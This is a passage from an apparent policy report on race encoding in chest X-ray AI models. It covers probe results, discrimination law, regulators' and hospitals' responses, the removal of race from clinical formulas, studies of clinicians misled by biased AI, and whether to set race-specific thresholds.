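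The *Essop* ruling makes a probe much less important to an indirect discrimination claim. In Glocker and colleagues' matched Stanford test set, a single threshold for all patients missed more pleural effusions in Black patients than in White patients. A claimant could present the shared threshold as the neutral practice and the extra missed cases as the disadvantage. Neither step depends on what the model encodes, so a negative probe result wouldn't defeat the claim.

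Tests of how the model works become relevant when the organisation has to justify using the model. If weaker race encoding makes a model fairer and no less accurate, as it did for some of Brown and colleagues' heart models, a claimant can argue that a less harmful alternative existed.

Evidence that a model uses race matters most for direct discrimination, because it bears on whether a patient would have received a different score if their race had been different. It isn't conclusive, because the different score would also have to disadvantage the patient compared with someone medically similar, and nobody has a reliable way to make that comparison for race on an X-ray.

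Setting a lower threshold for Black patients would narrow the gap in missed effusions, but it could create a legal problem because it would deliberately treat patients differently by race. Thresholds based on the X-ray view avoid that problem. Using age is easier to justify than using race in the United States, where the Age Discrimination Act permits some uses of age that a programme needs for its normal operation.

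### The case for requiring probes

A probe can give results long before there are enough diagnoses to compare errors across groups, because it requires group labels but not diagnoses. If a hospital has 500 patients from one group and only 15 of them are ill, its estimate of a product's sensitivity for that group is very imprecise. For the same 500 patients, a trained probe's AUROC of 0.80 would be uncertain by only about 0.02 either way, provided that the other groups are large. For rare diseases and small groups, a probe may be the only precise measurement available before the product goes on sale.

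A probe might also help identify fairness problems that appear only when the product reaches a new hospital, since Yang and colleagues found that low encoding of sensitive attributes helped predict fairness elsewhere. A regulator usually has to decide whether to approve national sale based on tests at a few hospitals, so even modest evidence of this kind would be useful.

There is a stronger case for probing a model for the hospital or scanner than for race, and doing so requires no data on sensitive attributes. If a company took most of its positive cases from one hospital and most of its negative cases from another, a regulator could reasonably ask for a hospital probe and then for a test on data where hospital and diagnosis are unrelated.

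A mandatory probe would also discourage false claims. A company may sincerely tell buyers that its model is "blind to race" because race was not an input. A positive probe result shows the claim is wrong, even if the model is fair.

### The case against

A positive probe result barely helps a regulator decide which models to investigate, because nearly every model would test positive. Suppose 20 of 100 models are unfair, and a probe finds race in all 20 but also in 76 of the 80 fair ones. Of the 96 models that test positive, 21% are unfair, compared with 20% of all 100.

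A stricter pass mark wouldn't solve this. Brown and colleagues' biased and balanced models encoded age about equally well, so both would have passed or both would have failed. Scores also depend on how an auditor selects the images, so a company could lower its score by choosing a favorable sample.

Companies could also learn to pass the test without helping patients. A rule based on linear probes would reward linear erasure, which can leave nearly all the information recoverable by a flexible probe. More thorough removal can do harm, and in Parikh and colleagues' experiment it worsened calibration.

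Requiring companies to report a probe score, without setting a pass mark, would reduce but not eliminate the incentive to hide encoding. Buyers would probably still prefer a product with a race AUROC of 0.60 to one with 0.80, even if the second missed fewer cases in every group. Developers might respond by removing age, which several models use partly for sound medical reasons.

Regulators can find serious problems in a model's output records without access to its internals. In Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. These records don't show whether the errors fell unequally on patient groups, but regulators could check this if the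 records included each patient's race, sex and age.

On this evidence, regulators have good reason to require subgroup error rates from every product, but little reason to require a race probe from all of them. Probes are more useful as a follow-up, for instance when a group is too small for reliable error rates or when an update changes which hospitals supply the training data. Regulators should then request the probe's score along with comparisons, including a flexible probe and an untrained network.

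### Four findings and the responses they support

| Finding | What it establishes | Response it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | The attribute is recoverable from the representation | Request error rates by group and correct any claim that the model is blind to the attribute |
| Encoding with evidence of use | Changing the attribute's trace changes the output | Ask for a medical justification and for error rates at other hospitals |
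| Subgroup gap without evidence of use | The product makes more errors in one group | Check labels, patient mix and chance, then require a remedy, a warning or restricted use |
| Negative probe with no subgroup data | One probe failed to recover the attribute | Treat fairness as untested and require subgroup data |

When there is evidence that a model uses a sensitive attribute, the questions a regulator asks should depend on the attribute. If a chest X-ray model relies on age, the company may be able to show that this improves diagnosis without increasing missed disease in younger patients. Reliance on race is harder to defend. Runquist offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry as an input, but they are meant for variables that someone chose to include. A model that infers race from an image has had no such review, so the company would have to justify the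 use of race afterwards. If it can't, a regulator could ask it to retrain the model and show that errors didn't increase in any group.

A regulator can act on a gap before knowing its cause. If a product on sale missed as many clots in younger patients as the foundation models in the pulmonary embolism audit did, and the result held up in a larger sample, the regulator could warn against using the product to rule out clots in those patients. The warning would protect them while the company looked for the cause. The permanent remedy, which could be a new threshold or a better model, would depend on what the company found.

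A negative probe result is the finding most likely to mislead, because a company can present it as proof of fairness. A more flexible probe might have found the attribute, as Sourget and colleagues' tests showed. Even if every available probe failed, the product could still miss more disease in one group because its training images were poorly labeled or too few. Until the company has counted those errors, a regulator can let it state on the product label only that it hasn't tested the product's accuracy by group.

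## What clinicians and hospitals can conclude from a probe

A hospital may learn what a product encodes long before a regulator asks about it. Suppose a vendor's report or a published paper shows that a probe can predict patients' race from a chest X-ray tool's internal representations with an AUROC of 0.80. The hospital already uses the tool to flag possible pleural effusions, and its radiologists want to know whether to treat those flags differently for Black patients.

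### The next patient

A radiologist can learn almost nothing about the next patient from the figure of 0.80. It measures how well a probe ranks patients by race. A radiologist can't use it to tell whether the disease score is wrong, in which direction to correct it, or which of the tool's outputs to distrust. In Glocker and colleagues' matched Stanford test, only the gap for pleural effusion remained.

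A measured gap in error rates is more informative but still changes little for one patient. Suppose 20% of each group has an effusion and the tool has the error rates from Glocker and colleagues' original test set. If the tool doesn't flag a scan, the chance of an effusion is then 7.9% for a Black patient and 6.8% for a White patient. That difference would hardly change how a radiologist reads the scan. But the same gap in error rates means 12 more missed cases among every 200 Black patients with an effusion than among the same number of White patients with one, which matters a great deal to whoever chooses the tool and its settings.

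### What to ask the vendor

The hospital should ask for the information it needs to interpret the 0.80:

- **What does the same probe score on an untrained network?** It should also report the score on a network trained on everyday photographs. In Glocker and colleagues' study that network came close to 0.80.
- **Does the tool use race?** The vendor should have tested the finished model, not a retrained classifier.
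- **How many ill patients in each group did the tool catch and miss?** The vendor should give counts as well as percentages, and name the hospitals.
- **What threshold is in force?** The vendor may have measured its error rates at a different one.

If a hospital raises the tool's threshold to reduce false alarms, the gap between groups in the share of ill patients the tool catches can widen without any change to the model. Suppose ill patients' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 2 in one group and 1.5 in another. At a threshold of 0, the tool catches 97.7% of ill patients in the first group and 93.3% in the second, a gap of 4.4 points. At 1 it catches 84.1% and 69.1%, and at 1.5 it catches 69.1% and 50.0%, a gap of 19.1 points.

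Published results can't replace a hospital's own. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review of 27 studies, found lower sensitivity or more underdiagnosis for minority groups in some settings. Performance varied with the model, the type of image and the patients.

Someone at the hospital also has to be responsible for asking. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association brief that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. Runquist assigns specific decisions to specific hospital leaders and suggests a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

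### Age, sex and race as medical evidence

If the vendor finds that the tool uses an attribute, the hospital has to judge whether that attribute is medical evidence or a shortcut. Age is often evidence, but a model that predicts pneumonia whenever it detects thin, elderly bones is using age as a shortcut. The hospital can check whether age still improves the diagnosis at another hospital, where the link between age and disease may be different.

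Sex can be evidence because it affects what a normal scan looks like. A heart of a given width may be normal for a man but enlarged for a woman. Sex would be a shortcut if most of the male patients in the training set came from intensive care and the model learned to rate all men as sicker.

The case for using race is weaker. An earlier brief from the health policy organisation KFF, *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, says that some diseases are more common in people with certain genetic ancestry, but that ancestry correlates poorly with the racial categories in common use. A hospital should therefore ask whether the vendor can replace race with something a doctor can measure, such as blood pressure or kidney function.

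### How medicine removed race from its formulas

Doctors have already argued about the use of race in simple formulas, such as those that estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Older equations raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16% to 18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. The adjustment would have raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, so the patient could not have started building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

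The equation that specialists recommended in 2021 keeps age and sex but drops race. The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025) recounts that the national transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022 and told transplant programmes in January 2023 to correct the waiting times of affected Black patients. More than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time credit, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*. The study behind that article linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, but it compared rates before and after the change, so other developments may have contributed to the increase.

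Other formulas no longer use race either. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean used to rate Black and Hispanic women as 20 percent less likely to succeed than White women. NYU Langone now uses a version without race. The American Heart Association has removed race from a common calculator of heart disease risk, WHYY reports. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

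Progress is uneven, however. *For The Record* cites a study that identified 48 clinical calculators with a race term, and only seven of them had a version without one. DiMe's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare step 3* reports that eight institutions in one coalition chose to replace race-adjusted lung tests, but five were still planning the change in 2024 because of equipment and software costs. Even the new kidney equation isn't used everywhere. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for doctors and pharmacists to use race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

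### Why deleting race doesn't work for an image

Removing race from the kidney equation guarantees that two patients with the same creatinine, age and sex get the same estimate. An X-ray tool has no race term to remove because its input is the image, and Gichoya and colleagues found that information about race is spread across the whole image.

Deleting the race field from the hospital's records would make things worse, because the tool would produce the same scores from the same pixels and the hospital could no longer count the tool's errors by racial group. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2026) warns that as AI tools spread, biases from older race-based formulas may become harder to detect and correct. An X-ray model trained on diagnoses that relied on such a formula could learn the formula's effects without receiving the formula or the patient's race.

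### Can clinicians catch a biased tool's mistakes?

A hospital might keep a biased tool in the hope that its doctors will notice the errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians do notice them in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

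Each participant was asked to diagnose two patients unaided and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the participants also saw explanations, shown as highlighted areas on the X-ray. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
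| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. Some explanations made the problem clear by showing that the model used low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

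Without explanations, the biased model did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good. If a tool behaved like the biased model for more than about 20% of patients and like the standard model for the rest, these clinicians would have been better off without it. That estimate assumes the effects would be the same in a real hospital, where doctors have more information and can consult colleagues.

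Wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that bad advice can strongly influence experts, but because the advice was simulated and wrong unusually often, it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

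### Newer studies of explanations

Explanations can help with some tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their average balanced accuracy, the mean of their accuracy on scans with and without lesions, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. They found 90.4% of the scans with lesions either way, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. Highlighting lesions may have helped because a lesion has a location that a radiologist can check.

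*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) reports that explanations brought no clear benefit to 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when highlighted images were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

Written explanations can also mislead clinicians. In *Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays with a tool that was right 70% of the time. Text explanations made them rely on the tool too much, though less so when a heat map was added. Medically accurate explanations also misled them when the tool's diagnosis was wrong. Generated text can introduce bias too. *Beyond Accuracy* warns that a language model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or pain even when its answer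 stays the same.

Heat maps can reveal bias to a researcher who knows what to look for. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2024) planted a bias in a known part of synthetic brain scans, and the maps highlighted it. But it averaged the maps over many scans, whereas a doctor usually looks at one scan at a time. Racial bias would be even harder to spot, because nobody knows where race appears on a chest X-ray.

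Telling people directly about the bias may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested charts that warned decision-makers about an AI's possible ethnic bias during each decision. The charts made decisions fairer, but the cases concerned parole, not medicine. Warnings could also make doctors ignore good advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), some participants relied too little on an AI after noticing its systematic errors.

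### What the hospital can do

A race AUROC of 0.80 justifies a local check but none of the stronger responses.

| Choice | Evidence needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Validate locally | Reliable diagnoses and patient records | Small groups give imprecise results |
| Change the threshold | Similar AUROC in each group but shifted scores | More false alarms |
| Restrict use | Errors concentrated in an identifiable setting | Some patients lose the tool's benefits |
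| Demand a fix | A repeatable gap on images the hospital keeps private | The vendor improves the probe score but not the errors |
| Withdraw the tool | Doctors do worse with it than without it | Patients it helped lose out |

Local validation should cover how doctors use the tool as well as the tool itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. If these records show that radiologists often change a correct reading to a wrong one after seeing the tool's flag, the hospital has found harm that testing the tool alone would miss.

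### Should each racial group have its own threshold?

Suppose the hospital finds that the tool catches 80% of effusions in White patients and 71% in Black patients. The tool ranks patients equally well within each group, with an AUROC of 0.92, but gives Black patients lower scores whether or not they have an effusion. This example is invented and assumes that scores are normally distributed. The hospital can lower the threshold for everyone or only for Black patients.

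| Threshold | Effusions caught, Black / White | False alarm rate, Black / White |
|---|---|---|
| Current, shared | 71% / 80% | 7% / 12% |
| Lower, shared | 80% / 87% | 12% / 19% |
| Lower for Black patients only | 80% / 80% | 12% / 12% |

Separate thresholds would equalise both error rates and leave White patients' results unchanged. The ethical case for them is that two equally ill people should have the same chance of an accurate diagnosis. Lowering the shared threshold helps Black patients just as much as separate thresholds would, but it adds false alarms for White patients and doesn't close the gap between the groups.

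The objection to a separate threshold is that it puts race back into the formula. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 for Black patients has the same effect as adding 0.3 to each of their scores. Staff would also have to decide which threshold applies to patients who are of mixed race or decline to state their race. A shift that is correct on average may be wrong for many individuals, which was also a problem with the kidney adjustment.

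Supporters of the lower threshold can reply that it would catch more disease in Black patients, whereas the old kidney adjustment made them seem healthier and delayed their care. The policy that restored lost waiting time also applied only to Black patients. However, that policy corrected a known error in each patient's record, while a threshold would apply a group average to every future patient.

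DiMe's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare step 4* acknowledges the concern that removing race could make clinical tools less precise. It recommends a "race-conscious" approach that relies on the most relevant, evidence-based factors rather than broad racial categories. By that standard, the hospital should first look for the cause of the lower scores. If the cause is the X-ray view or a particular machine, the hospital can set thresholds by view or machine instead of by race.

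A hospital could face a discrimination claim whether it uses one threshold for all patients or race-specific thresholds, so it would need legal advice before adopting the latter. It would also need evidence that race-specific thresholds work on new patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) notes that threshold adjustment has had mixed success and involves trade-offs.

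### Restricting, fixing or withdrawing the tool

A hospital can restrict a tool's use on grounds other than patients' race. If most of the effusions the tool misses are on bedside X-rays, the hospital can stop using it for those X-rays. If the tool is reliable when it flags a scan but not when it clears one, radiologists can use it to decide which scans to read first and still read every scan themselves.

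When the hospital demands a fix, it should specify the result it wants, such as a sensitivity of at least 80% in each group with no more than 15% false alarms. A vendor who instead offers a lower AUROC for the probe that predicts race hasn't shown that the tool misses fewer cases.

A gap between groups isn't enough to justify withdrawing a tool, because the tool may still help the group it serves worst. Suppose radiologists working alone find 70% of effusions in Black patients and 80% in White patients, and with the tool they find 78% and 90%. The tool widens the gap from 10 points to 12, but withdrawing it would mean missing eight more effusions for every 100 Black patients who have one. If radiologists using the tool instead found only 65% of effusions in Black patients, the hospital should stop using it until the vendor fixes it.
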